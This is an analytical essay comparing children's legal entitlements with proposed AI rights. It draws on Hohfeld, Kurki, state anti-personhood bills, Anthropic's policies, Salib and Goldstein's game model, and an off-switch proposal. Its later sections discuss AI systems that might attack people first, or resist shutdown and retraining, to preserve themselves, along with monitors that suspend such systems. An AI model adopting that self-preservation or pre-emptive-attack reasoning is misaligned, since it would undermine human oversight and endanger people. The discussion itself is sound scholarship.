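UNICEF mostly follows the Committee and adds six questions for governments to answer before they choose an age. They include whether a fixed age is necessary, what harm comes from protecting children too much or too little, and what children themselves think. UNICEF states that age is never an adequate proxy for capacity, yet it defends fixed ages for marriage, work, sexual consent and crime. These views are compatible because a rule can be justified without being accurate about every child.

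One of its arguments against marriage before eighteen is that people's capacities develop well into their twenties. As with the age of consent, this also counts against allowing marriage at eighteen. Its stronger argument for a fixed age is that whoever assesses a girl's capacity to marry may be biased or have an interest in the answer.

UNICEF warns that a high age of sexual consent can leave adolescents less safe. If the law treats willing sex between sixteen-year-olds as a crime, they may avoid asking for contraception or medical advice, or may marry early to escape punishment. This objection is about whether the law works, so it should matter even to someone who thinks sixteen-year-olds are too young for sex.

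### One age, several ages or individual tests

The simplest alternative is to grant every adult entitlement on one birthday. Everyone would know the age, and a shopkeeper or bank clerk could check it on an identity card. A single age would also stop a government from choosing a low age for burdens such as criminal responsibility and a high one for benefits such as the vote.

The entitlements require different things, so no single age is likely to suit them all. A single age would also remove every childhood protection at once, which is already hard on young people leaving council care. The case for a single age is stronger if it marks only the end of the process, when nobody still holds a proxy power over the young person.

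Several fixed ages reduce these problems but still misclassify people. Testing each person would avoid this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four objections: testing everyone would be a huge task, people would disagree about what to test, the procedure might be biased, and officials could misuse it. The last two have precedent in the United States, where Southern states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting.

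The legal scholar Samantha Godwin replied in 2011 that the state should bear the burden of testing, since it risks seriously wronging competent people by denying them rights. The encyclopedia overstates the problems with testing when it calls them insuperable, because states already test millions of drivers and doctors regularly decide whether a fifteen-year-old understands a treatment. Testing is harder to defend where there is no agreed standard of success, as with voting, or where officials gain by failing people.

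A legislature can also combine the two methods by fixing an age from which everyone has the power and letting younger people gain it by showing that they understand the decision. The UN Committee recommends this for medical treatment. Nobody is worse off than under the fixed age alone, because a child who fails the assessment still gains the power at that age.

She may still be treated unfairly compared with others who pass a capacity test. UNICEF reports that adults are quicker to assume incapacity in girls than in boys. A confident child whose parents know the doctor will probably do better than a shy one. CRIN suggests assessing the adults too, by asking whether they can explain the choice clearly and accept the child's answer without applying pressure.

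### Franklin-Hall on the stages of life

All these proposals treat age as a sign of something else, such as understanding or vulnerability. *On Becoming an Adult* (Andrew Franklin-Hall, 2013) argues that a person's stage of life matters independently of their competence. A girl of sixteen and a man of forty may reason equally well. Most people would accept a law that keeps her in education for two more years, but would be outraged by one that sent him back to school, however much he might learn there.

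Their competence can't explain the difference. On Franklin-Hall's view, the man is already living the life his upbringing prepared him for, while the girl is still preparing for hers, so compelling him intrudes more on his authority over his own life. If he is right, premise 3 of the consistency argument is false for some entitlements even when nobody is in danger. A legislature could have good reason to make a competent girl study, and to delay her immunity from being overruled about it. Her stage of life seems a weaker reason to stop her from voting or making a will, since neither interferes with preparing for adulthood.

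One objection is that the law helps to create the stage that Franklin-Hall relies on. Sixteen-year-olds are preparing for adult life partly because the law keeps them in education and limits their work. The stage also ends at different times for different people. Some of the young carers UNICEF describes earn the money, cook and bring up their siblings after their parents have died. A fifteen-year-old girl in that position is already running a household, and an official who overrules her about it intrudes on the life she is leading.

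The argument is weakest for a young person who will not live to be an adult. If a fifteen-year-old boy with incurable cancer refuses a treatment that would give him a few more months, the need to prepare him for adult life cannot justify overruling him. There may be other reasons to overrule him, such as doubt about whether he understands the choice, but they concern his competence or welfare, not his stage of life.

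## Sorting proposed AI entitlements by kind

People use the word "rights" as loosely when discussing AI systems as they do when discussing children. An AI system doesn't reach an age of majority, but a statute or a company's decision could still change its position. For each proposal, we can therefore ask whose position would change, which of Hohfeld's eight positions it is, and towards whom.

| Proposal | Kind of entitlement | Who would bear the duty or lose the power | What it would leave out |
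|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from cruel treatment | Claim | Users, owners and developers would have a duty not to treat the system cruelly | Any say in how people use it |
| Protection from deletion | Claim | Whoever stores the system, usually its developer, would have a duty to keep it | A claim that anybody run it |
| Freedom to leave an interaction | Liberty | The user and the company would lose any claim that it continue | A claim that nobody start the interaction again |
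| Making contracts | Power | People who deal with the system could come under duties to it | Protection from bad bargains |
| Owning property | Claims, liberties and powers together | Everyone else would have a duty to leave the property alone | The ability to manage it without help |
| Suing | Power | Defendants would be exposed to judgments in its favour | A good case |
| Immunity from shutdown or alteration | Immunity, together with a claim | The owner, the developer and the courts would lose the power to authorise either | A claim to electricity and repairs |

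An AI system protected from shutdown or retraining would need a claim that nobody do either, and an immunity against anyone else permitting them. The claim forbids the physical act of switching off the computer, but the immunity is needed to stop others from using what Hohfeld calls a power to change the system's legal position and allow the shutdown. A patient's refusal of surgery is likewise final only if she has an immunity as well as her claim against the surgeon. A law could grant an AI system the claim alone, for example by forbidding a company to delete a model unless a regulator agreed.

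Any of these entitlements could hold against some people but not others. For example, a law might forbid users from tormenting a chatbot but leave its developer free to retrain it.

It is also harder to say who would hold these entitlements. A company can run one set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, in thousands of conversations at once. The freedom to leave a conversation seems to belong to the copy in it, while a claim against deletion seems to belong to the model whose weights somebody might erase. If one copy signed a contract, a court would have to decide whether the contract also bound the other copies.

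### Personhood in separable parts

Most of the public argument is about whether AI systems should be legal persons, and it treats this as a single question. It nearly is one on what Kurki calls the orthodox view, which counts anything with legal rights or duties as a person. Kurki objects that laws against cruelty arguably give animals rights, yet hardly any lawyer considers animals persons. Enslaved people in the American South could appeal against criminal convictions, although the law treated them as property for most purposes.

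Under Kurki's bundle theory, legal personhood consists of many separable elements, and a typical person has most of them. The passive elements require no action from the holder, so an infant can have them all. The active elements are responsibility for one's actions and the power to manage one's own rights.

| Element | Infant | Adult | Animal, as a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong protection of life, liberty and body | Yes | Yes | No, only from some mistreatment |
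| Can own property | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nobody can own them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can sue, if necessary through a representative | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can make contracts without a representative | No | Yes | No |
| Bears legal responsibility | No | Yes | No |

Children acquire the active elements in stages. In Finland, a child's legal custodians decide which religious community she belongs to until she is twelve. From twelve, they need her written consent to change it, and from fifteen she can join or leave a community herself with their written consent. At eighteen she decides alone. Kurki describes what the child gains at twelve as a negative competence, a power to prevent a change. In Hohfeld's terms, it is an immunity against her custodians that she can give up by consenting. At fifteen she gains a power to start a change, but her custodians can block its use until she is eighteen.

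Kurki applies similar steps to AI systems. The law could treat a contract made by an AI system as its owner's act, as it does when the owner signs with a pen. It could instead recognise the contract as the system's own, and either let somebody cancel it or make it final. The system's assets could belong entirely to its owner, be kept separate under an arrangement the owner can revoke, or be permanently separate. Responsibility for harm could stay with the owner, pass to the system in some cases, or pass to it in nearly all.

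The parts are separable, but some are of little use alone. A self-driving car can't compensate an injured pedestrian unless it has money. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, imagines an AI trader that calculates that insider dealing is profitable even after allowing for the risk of a fine. A court could deter the trader by raising the fine, but only if the trader owned something. Otherwise the court would need another sanction, such as disabling the trader.

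AI systems could also acquire the elements in a different order from children. The 2019 chapter argues that only an AI system that matters for its own sake could have an infant's purely passive personhood. A system that does not matter in this way could still be a person because of its powers and duties, since its trading partners need only to rely on its behaviour. It could sign contracts without having any interest that a law against cruelty could protect.

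A law's wording can suggest more than it grants. Virginia gives a delivery robot on the pavement "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian", and the sensible reading is that the operator gains a liberty to send the robot along the pavement. The philosopher David Gunkel takes the wording to mean that the state has given robots rights. Kurki doubts this because the statute also refers to the rights of bicycles, and because a driver who ran over a robot would presumably have to compensate its owner.

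### Fitting rights to abilities

*Artificial agents among us* (Laukyte 2017) bases an AI system's entitlements on what it can do. The argument starts from companies, which have rights although they aren't human. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group is an agent if it represents its surroundings, has goals and acts on both. To be a person in their sense, it must also be able to take part in a system of mutual obligations. Laukyte argues that an artificial agent meeting the same conditions should have similar rights. A thermostat acts on the difference between the room's temperature and its setting, but it would not qualify for rights because it cannot take part in a system of mutual obligations.

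Laukyte calls this the competence approach. Each agent would receive "enabling rights" fitted to its abilities, so an agent that could negotiate and keep agreements might gain the power to contract, along with a duty to perform its contracts. Laukyte judges ability by behaviour and does not ask whether the agent is conscious. In 2017, the hardest condition for machines to meet was making moral judgements. Today's language models can reason about moral choices at length, so this obstacle is now much smaller on a behavioural test.

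The approach works best for powers. Cowden argued that powers are the only one of Hohfeld's four entitlements that require competence. A baby, for example, can hold the other three without it. Suppose one AI system bargains well but feels nothing, while another can suffer but can't bargain. The first has the ability that contracts require. The second needs protection from cruelty, and no test of skill would reveal that need. A supporter of the approach could count the capacity to suffer or benefit as an ability, but Laukyte considers a theory based on interests and finds it too restrictive, partly because it might exclude the natural environment.

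Being able to do something doesn't give an agent a good case for being allowed to do it. Parliament withholds the power to make a will even from capable seventeen-year-olds, and an AI system that can break into bank accounts has no claim to be allowed to do so. Laukyte accepts that abilities aren't enough and would also ask what kind of society a new right would help to create. List and Pettit use a narrower test for groups, which should have rights only where this benefits human beings. If the same test were applied to AI systems, a legislature could give them the power to contract because it was good for trade, and withdraw that power when it no longer was.

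(The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also argue for giving AI systems private-law rights, on grounds of human safety.)

### What Anthropic has given its models

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, could end conversations in its consumer apps. Anthropic intended the feature only for rare cases, such as when a user remained abusive after the model had repeatedly tried to change the subject. The models were not supposed to end a conversation with a user who might be about to harm themselves or somebody else. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether its models had any moral status, and described the feature as a precaution with few drawbacks in case they did.

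In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had released publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. It also committed to interviewing each model before retiring it and recording any preferences about future models, but not to acting on those preferences. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to behave. There, Anthropic says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases, and asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it.

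The company can withdraw any of this. Whether that means none of it is an entitlement depends on the kind of entitlement.

A person can have a liberty that someone else can revoke. A neighbour invited into a house may have to leave when the householder asks, but until then he is not trespassing. Claude's ability to end a conversation is similar, if we apply Hohfeld's terms to Anthropic's own rules, since the law places no duties on Claude. Under those rules, Claude has a liberty to stop replying in certain cases. It also has a small power over the user, who can't send further messages in that conversation. But it has no immunity against Anthropic removing the feature, and no claim to be left alone, because the user can immediately open a new conversation or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

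A claim exists only if somebody else owes a duty. If John could cancel his debt to Mary by changing his mind, he would not owe her anything. Similarly, no model has a claim to have its weights kept if Anthropic is free to drop its policy of keeping them whenever it likes.

But the company made the commitment publicly, and a promise normally binds the person who makes it until the other party releases them. It is hard to say who the other party is. Anthropic addressed its announcement to the public, so perhaps its customers can complain if it deletes a model. The model would then resemble the child in Sreenivasan's example, who benefits when you keep a promise you made to your brother. An interest theorist could say that Anthropic owes the duty to the model too, but only if the model has interests that deletion would harm, and nobody knows whether it does.

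Even if the company keeps its promise to preserve a model's weights, the model can stay out of use indefinitely, because stored weights do nothing until somebody runs them. The promise also lasts only as long as the company, and a liquidator selling its computers might not feel bound by it.

The aim of widening Claude's autonomy gives it no entitlement yet. A parent who tells a ten-year-old that she can have a front-door key when she is responsible enough has not given her a key, and the parent will decide when she is ready. An age threshold is more secure because it takes that decision away from the person who might prefer to wait. For example, an eighteen-year-old can make a will even if everyone who knows her thinks she is foolish.

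The models therefore have, at most, a revocable liberty, a small revocable power and the benefit of a promise. These may still be worth having. Most of what a young child is allowed to do at home also depends on her parents' continuing permission. But a child also has some claims that her parents cannot cancel and that a court will enforce against them, and Anthropic's measures give its models no such claims.

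### State laws against AI personhood

Some American legislatures have tried to settle whether AI can be a legal person before the question reaches a court. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026) traces the first such statute to Idaho in 2022, when Representative Tammy Nichols warned the state House about orangutans with legal rights, trees that owned themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Idaho then enacted a rule that artificial intelligence, along with animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects, "shall not be granted personhood". Utah followed in 2024 with a statute that bars public bodies from granting or recognising the personhood of anything on a longer list, which also includes AI.

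Both statutes deny AI systems the status of a person without naming any of the entitlements that go with it. Their most direct effect is to take a power away from public bodies. A Utah court, for example, can't declare an AI system a person. The legislature could repeal the statute, so AI systems face a disability that lasts only as long as lawmakers want it to.

SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* counts North Dakota as a third state with such a ban. Liebman explains that the bill introduced there in 2023 contained one, but legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" before passing the bill. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported in April that Tennessee's legislature had passed a bill against AI personhood and that Oklahoma's House had passed another. The Oklahoma bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, said that AI should have no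 more rights than a hammer.

In September 2026, Kentucky representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill that would ensure AI isn't considered a person and would stop people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is much more detailed than the Idaho and Utah statutes, which makes it easier to classify.

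| Subject | What the bill would do | Whose position it would fix |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Declare AI systems nonsentient for all purposes of state law | Nobody's directly, since this is a statement of fact |
| Marriage | Make any marriage to an AI system void | A disability for the system, and for a human who wants to marry it |
| Company office | Make any appointment of an AI system as a director or manager void | A disability for the system and for the company |
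| Property | Treat assets that an AI system generates as belonging to the person responsible for it | The system could hold no owner's claims, and that person would hold them |
| Liability | Make any attempt to hold an AI system liable void | An immunity for the system, while its owner or user answers for the harm |
| Supervision | Require owners to oversee systems that could affect people's welfare or safety | A duty on owners |

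*H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) lists marriage, leadership of a business, property and "bearing liability" together as things that the bill prohibits to AI systems. The first three prohibitions deny an AI system something useful, but the last spares it a burden, as English law spares a child under ten from conviction. The last is therefore an immunity, since a court would have no power to give judgment against the system, though the term sounds strange for something that the bill treats as a thing.

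An immunity for one party can let another escape, as a seven-year-old's did for his parents in *Walters v Lunt*, the tricycle case. The Ohio bill aims to close a similar gap by making the owner or user responsible for harm even if somebody misused the system. Under the bill, labelling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" does not by itself reduce anyone's liability. Closing this gap is probably the best argument for such bills, since a company could otherwise put a risky AI system in a separate legal person with no money and leave victims with only that entity to sue.

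The ban on AI directors addresses another possible way for an AI system to control legal powers without being a person. If an AI system runs a company, the company can own property and sue, and the system decides how it uses those powers. Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey, who argued in 2024 that Idaho should repeal its rule on AI because the rule conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations", meaning companies that AI operates.

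Ohio has not enacted the bill. The Ohio House of Representatives' page *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, when the technology industry group TechNet testified against it. In *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, Trau (2026) reported on 9 November that the state still had no substantial AI regulation and was unlikely to pass any before the legislature's December deadline. Bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of the two-year session, so a supporter would have to reintroduce this one.

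### Duties to treat AI systems well

None of the state laws denying AI personhood forbids anyone to treat an AI system well. A developer in Idaho is as free as one in California to store old weights or let a chatbot end a conversation. It is harder to say whether a state with such a law could still require unwilling people to treat AI systems well.

Kurki's 2019 chapter imagines a legislature passing a Robot Welfare Act because people have come to think that household robots feel pain. The Act forbids gratuitous cruelty towards the robots. They would then hold rights under the interest theory if they mattered for their own sake, but Kurki would not call them persons, because people could still own them and switch them off. They would probably become persons if nobody could own them and the law treated shutting one down as attempted homicide.

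On the orthodox view, having even one right would make the robots persons, so the Act would conflict with a ban on AI personhood unless the duty it imposes were owed to the public or to nobody in particular. But the Idaho and Utah statutes that deny personhood to AI also deny it to animals, and both states punish cruelty to animals. If those cruelty laws are compatible with the ban, a similar law for robots should be too.

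The robots would lack a way to enforce the duty. Kurki includes standing to sue and the status of a crime victim among the elements of personhood, and without them the robots would depend on prosecutors and their owners for enforcement. An owner who mistreats his own robot will not complain about it. Children face a similar difficulty when the adult who should speak for them is hurting them, but a court can appoint somebody else to sue in a child's name.

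The Ohio bill would create a further obstacle by declaring AI systems nonsentient "for all purposes" of Ohio law. Cruelty usually means causing needless suffering, and under the declaration no Ohio court could find that an AI system had suffered, whatever the evidence. A later legislature could still pass a welfare law that overrode the declaration, or protect AI systems for other reasons, such as their value to researchers or to people attached to them. But the declaration would settle a factual question in advance, and the legal answer would stay the same if the science changed. The bill could have made owners responsible for harm without declaring AI systems nonsentient.

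North Dakota's original wording would have ruled out more than Idaho's or Utah's. It denied AI systems personhood "or any right personhood entails", which a court might have read as excluding each protection separately. It would also have applied to corporations, which could hardly do business without the right to own property.

Liebman thinks that the statutes do harm even where they change little in law, because calling something a nonperson helps to justify violence against it. This is a claim about attitudes, which the statutes' wording can't prove. People owned and killed animals long before Idaho declared that animals were not persons. Liebman's objection about the courts is stronger. Judges have often told campaigners for animals to take their case to the legislature, and in these two states the legislatures have responded by stopping judges from considering that case.

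People can also create enforceable duties for an AI system's benefit without giving the system any rights. Anthropic could promise a charity by contract that it would preserve its models' weights. If the company deleted them, the charity could sue, and no court would have to decide whether a model was a person. But the charity would hold the claim and could waive it, so the models would depend on the charity's good faith as well as Anthropic's.

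## The order in which AI entitlements should come

Children get claims to care at birth, liberties and powers as they become able to use them, and the final say over their own choices last. For AI systems, writers disagree about where to start. Some would begin with protection from harm, some with contracts and property, and some with duties to obey the law, while others would grant nothing. They disagree partly because some fear cruelty to systems that can suffer, while others fear violent conflict between AI systems and people, crimes by AI systems following orders, or a loss of human control.

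### Protections first

The argument for starting with protections also applies to babies, who can hold claims without any skill. If an AI system can suffer, that is a reason not to make it suffer, whether or not it can bargain or follow the law. If we can't tell whether it suffers, taking easy precautions seems better than waiting until we can.

We know that hunger is bad for a baby, but we are less sure what, if anything, is bad for an AI system. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) points out that philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is enough to make a being matter morally, or whether it must also feel pain or pleasure. Scientists also have several competing theories of how consciousness arises. A legislature that chose the wrong theory might protect software that feels nothing and leave out a system that suffers. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that people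 would honour protections that cost them money. Animals can suffer, yet factory farming is legal and common, and shoppers are unwilling to pay even a little more to end it.

These are good reasons to expect that a legislature would protect AI systems badly, but weaker reasons to grant something else first. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a power to make contracts might serve an AI system's welfare better than direct protection, because the system may know what is good for it when we don't. That could be true of a system that negotiates well, but not of one that can suffer and can't bargain.

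### Contracts, property and lawsuits first

Salib and Goldstein's main argument is about which AI entitlements would make people safer, and it doesn't depend on whether AI systems can suffer. They consider systems that have goals in conflict with ours, plan strategically, and have some chance of defeating us but can't be sure of it. Under today's law such a system is property. Its owner may switch it off or retrain it as soon as a more obedient one is available, and the police and courts would back the owner. A system that understands this has a reason to attack first, and people who expect it to attack have the same reason to act before it does.

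In a draft of the article, Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, humans and AI. Each can attack, which means trying to permanently disempower the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own projects.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If they ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for the humans, so both attack and get 1,000, although peace would have given each 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The figures are invented, and the result depends only on how the payoffs rank.

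Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off. A law against deleting or reprogramming it helps a little. In this version of the game, people can still make the AI work for them, but the law makes them treat it less harshly, so its payoff for obeying is 1,500 and theirs is 3,500. The AI now does better by obeying than by attacking, and people do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone, so neither side attacks.

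This peace is fragile. Suppose a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. To keep the peace, the AI must get more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000, and there isn't enough for both. The humans also lose by providing the protection and gain nothing from it, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will keep it up. If the AI is getting stronger every year, the humans may prefer to fight while they can still win.

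A contract is different because both sides gain from it. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. Without a court to enforce the deal, each side does best by taking what the other offers and giving nothing back, which is a small prisoner's dilemma. A court that makes the defaulter pay damages removes the incentive to cheat. In the model, honest dealing then earns each side 3 points and cheating earns 2.

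The two sides can't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, since after a breach there would be no court left to sue in. But they can make many small bargains, and an attack would end them all. At 3 points each, 1,667 bargains are worth 5,001 points, one more than a successful surprise attack.

That sum treats a bargain in the distant future as worth as much as one today. If each bargain is instead worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, even an endless series has a limited total, and here the total passes 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per bargain. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would, in general, only mean that more bargains were needed, but with a larger discount no number of bargains would be enough. Parties who trade thousands of times a day could easily have a discount that small between bargains, but parties who make a few large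 deals a year could not.

An attacker stands to lose only future trade, so past bargains don't restrain it, and an AI system that expected people soon to have nothing it wanted would have little reason to hold back. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300, because her half-hour is worth $500. An AI system might likewise hire people for work that it does better than they do, as long as its own time is scarce. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could fail, for instance if the AI valued the energy that keeps people alive more than it valued their work.

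Even when both sides gain from trade, a side that expects an attack does best by attacking first, so contract rights make peace more attractive but don't guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade calms human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today, and Israelis became more likely to vote for peace after researchers gave them the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares. But people can't copy themselves or do without one another's labour, so this evidence is a much weaker guide to how AI would behave.

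Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems less freedom than human adults have, withholding rights to self-improvement, reproduction and full privacy because each could let AI systems outgrow people or hide how strong they were. They would grant the private-law rights as soon as AI systems could use them to their own benefit, and compare this with the rule that children's contracts are generally unenforceable because children would agree to foolish ones. They think granting these rights too early is safer than granting them too late, partly because an early grant would show AI systems that people meant to cooperate. They expect that people would unite to take the rights back if this went badly. This weakens their argument a little, because AI systems have less reason to rely on rights that people can easily withdraw.

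### Duties first

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, would start with duties. They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents (systems that can carry out computer tasks as a skilled person would) and to require developers to design agents that refuse illegal orders. They worry most about agents working for governments. A human official may refuse a minister's order to break the law, but an agent built only to be loyal would obey. Suing afterwards is a poor safeguard in such cases because legal immunities often protect officials and the state.

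*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) argues that the duties should fall on the agent itself. No law currently applies to AI systems, so one told to follow the law has no legal duties to follow. A court could pretend that the law applied and ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken it, but this test doesn't work for laws that apply only to AI or for things no human can do, such as talking to hundreds of people at once, handing work to copies of themselves or wiping their own memory. Duties would also be needed to hold someone liable for an AI agent's actions as an employer is for an employee's, because that liability requires that the employee did something wrong. O'Keefe therefore proposes making AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but no rights. Legislatures could choose whether to add rights later.

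Hohfeld's scheme allows an AI agent to have duties without having any claims of its own. If the agent has a duty not to defraud a pensioner, the pensioner holds the matching claim. Saying that such an agent has "no rights" is slightly too strong, because it would still have liberties, but it would have no claims, powers or immunities.

Salib and Goldstein's point about punishment seems to count against this proposal, since an agent that owns nothing has nothing to lose. But O'Keefe and colleagues rely mainly on designing agents that are disposed to obey, whether or not they fear a fine. The two proposals are for different systems, because Salib and Goldstein are concerned with AIs that have goals their makers never intended, and in those AIs the design has already failed.

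It is harder to say how reliable design can be. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that a model trained by deep learning isn't code in the usual sense, and that nobody can reduce its behaviour to fixed rules. O'Keefe and colleagues don't propose fixed rules, since current models can already read statutes and reason about them. That deals with the old problem of translating law into code, but it doesn't show that a model which understands a law will follow it.

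Duties without matching entitlements can also be unfair, as they were to the boys who fought in Ethiopia's civil war. They can be unfair to AI agents only if the agents have interests of their own. If they do, a law that gave them all of an employee's duties and none of an employee's claims would be hard to defend, except as a first step.

### No entitlements

Opponents of AI personhood can start from how the law assigns responsibility now. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that courts and legislatures treat AI systems as objects wherever they have ruled on the matter. When an object does harm, the law normally looks for a person who is responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that even a company's responsibility traces back to human beings, and that personhood matters chiefly because the law can impose consequences that mean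 something to the person. If a fine means nothing to an AI system, fining the system mainly helps whoever would otherwise have paid.

Others, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark, have warned that rights for AI could make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) gives another reason for not granting even the first entitlement. American law historically reserved rights such as free speech for human beings, but because it develops by analogy, lawyers could argue from the rights of corporations to rights for AI. A government that grants one entitlement that looks harmless may find the next one harder to refuse.

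This argument is strong as long as somebody owns the system and can control it. It is harder to apply to an agent whose owner has died or can't be found. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests borrowing from maritime law, under which a creditor can sue a ship, and giving ownerless agents a kind of personhood for the sake of accountability, separate from any guarantee of welfare. But on Alexander and colleagues' reading, when the United States sued 422 casks of wine in 1828, the casks gained no legal standing and the court was only deciding who could have them. If that is right, a court could seize an ownerless agent's money and computers without making the agent a person, so the opponents can deal with this problem too.

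Opponents of AI entitlements have a weaker answer to Salib and Goldstein. If the danger comes from systems that expect people to delete them, refusing every entitlement does not reduce it. The opponents' best answer is not to build such systems, and Salib and Goldstein agree that a ban might be wise if it could be made to work. Existing law may also already give AI systems some entitlements. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company statutes let an algorithm direct a limited liability company, so the opponents may need new laws to keep AI systems without entitlements.

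### Hiring an AI agent

All of these orders assume that a legislature can grant one kind of entitlement and withhold the rest. The easiest way to check this assumption is to look at a single job.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who uses a team of AI agents instead of staff and leaves them unsupervised. If the agents do something wrong, it isn't clear that anyone is liable, because they are not legal persons and the founder did not direct their actions. Calling them agents doesn't settle the question, since *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that they aren't agents in the common-law sense. *Operational Agency* (2026) states that AI is currently property and has no rights or duties.

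Suppose a museum wants someone to catalogue 10,000 old photographs. An AI agent offers to do it for £4,000, which it would spend on computing time for its own project. Some of the photographs are private, and publishing them would cost the museum £10,000. The table adds one entitlement or duty at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

| What the law has added | If the museum doesn't pay | If the agent publishes the private photographs |
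|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent's owner sues and keeps the money | The museum sues the owner |
| A duty to obey the law | The same | The agent has done wrong too, but can't pay |
| Powers to contract and to sue | The agent wins £4,000, which goes to its owner | The museum has a contract only with the agent, which has no money |
| Ownership of property | The agent wins £4,000, but its owner can take it | The museum may find that the owner has emptied the account |
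| An immunity from having its earnings taken | The agent keeps the £4,000 | The museum can recover whatever the agent has |
| A claim not to be destroyed | The agent needn't hand over the money to survive | The agent is still there to be sued |

The power to contract can't be separated from the other steps, even in theory, because making a contract creates claims and duties. An agent with no claim to performance therefore has no power to contract. If the museum remained free not to pay, the agent would only have made it an offer.

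The other connections are practical, and the third row shows why they matter. In that row, the museum is worse off than under present law because it deals with an agent that has no money instead of an owner who has some. Giving an AI system the power to contract and nothing more would harm the people who dealt with it.

The immunity benefits those who deal with the agent as well as the agent itself. Salib and Goldstein cite the history of Portugal, where the Inquisition seized its victims' assets and often pursued merchants. Foreign traders became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, because a lender couldn't recover money from a debtor whom the Inquisition had imprisoned. The museum would be in the lender's position if the agent's owner could empty the agent's account. The immunity can have exceptions. A court must still be able to take the agent's money to pay the museum, and the state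 can tax it.

A legislature could protect the museum more simply by making the owner guarantee the work or insure it for £10,000. The agent could then have the power to contract without owning anything. This would be enough if the purpose was to make business easier, but it would not give a dangerous system a reason to keep the peace, because the agent would gain nothing from the job and lose nothing by attacking.

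Protections are easier to grant separately, because an official can enforce them for a system that has no powers. The law can also impose duties separately, provided that someone with money is liable for a breach. The power to contract is the entitlement that most needs to be granted alongside others.

### A right to exist and an off-switch

Opponents of AI entitlements worry most about an immunity from shutdown. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that AI systems could have fundamental rights even if people could still switch them off. They ask what American law should do if systems that qualify for such rights come to exist. They don't recommend building such systems, and they don't think today's language models qualify.

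If the law treated an AI system like a company, the state could shut it down, just as it can dissolve the companies it creates. But the state recognises the rights of natural persons without creating them, and Alexander and Simon think that an AI system treated as a natural person would have a right to go on existing. They distinguish a kill-switch, which deletes the system, from an off-switch, which stops it and saves its weights and current state so that somebody can restart it. Nothing similar is possible with human beings. Unlike a prisoner serving a sentence, a stored AI system experiences nothing and doesn't age.

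In Hohfeld's terms, the system would have an immunity from deletion, at least without a trial, but a liability to suspension. It would also have claims about how officials used their power to suspend it. Under the proposal:

1. A monitoring AI without rights of its own, such as the "Scientist AI" that Bengio has proposed, detects signs of danger and suspends the system at once.
2. A board of humans and AI persons reviews the case. A representative whom the system chose in advance speaks for it.
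3. The board either restores the system or keeps it suspended for a limited time.
4. At each later review the government has to justify continuing, perhaps by showing that no new technique would make the system safe.

The legal basis is the ordinary test for conflicts between fundamental rights, in which courts ask whether a restriction on one right has a legitimate aim and is the mildest that will achieve it. If suspending a system protects people as well as deleting it would, only suspension passes that test. Quarantine and the compulsory detention of dangerous psychiatric patients follow similar reasoning. A system that had already done serious harm would get a full trial, with a higher standard of proof, and might face permanent alteration or deletion.

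Suspending the system first and holding the hearing afterwards meets the objection that rights would cause delay. Alexander and Simon add that a system which trusts people to restart it has less reason to resist suspension. That depends on people restarting it, and Alexander and Simon accept that a suspension without end amounts to deletion. They are too optimistic in saying that a suspended system gives up no future opportunities. A system whose main project was caring for a particular patient might be restarted after the patient had died.

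The argument depends on whether storage is safe. If somebody could steal a stored system and start it, or if a copy were already running elsewhere, suspension would protect people less well than deletion, and the same legal test could favour the kill-switch. Bengio and the others could accept everything Alexander and Simon say about law and still disagree with them about the safety of storage.

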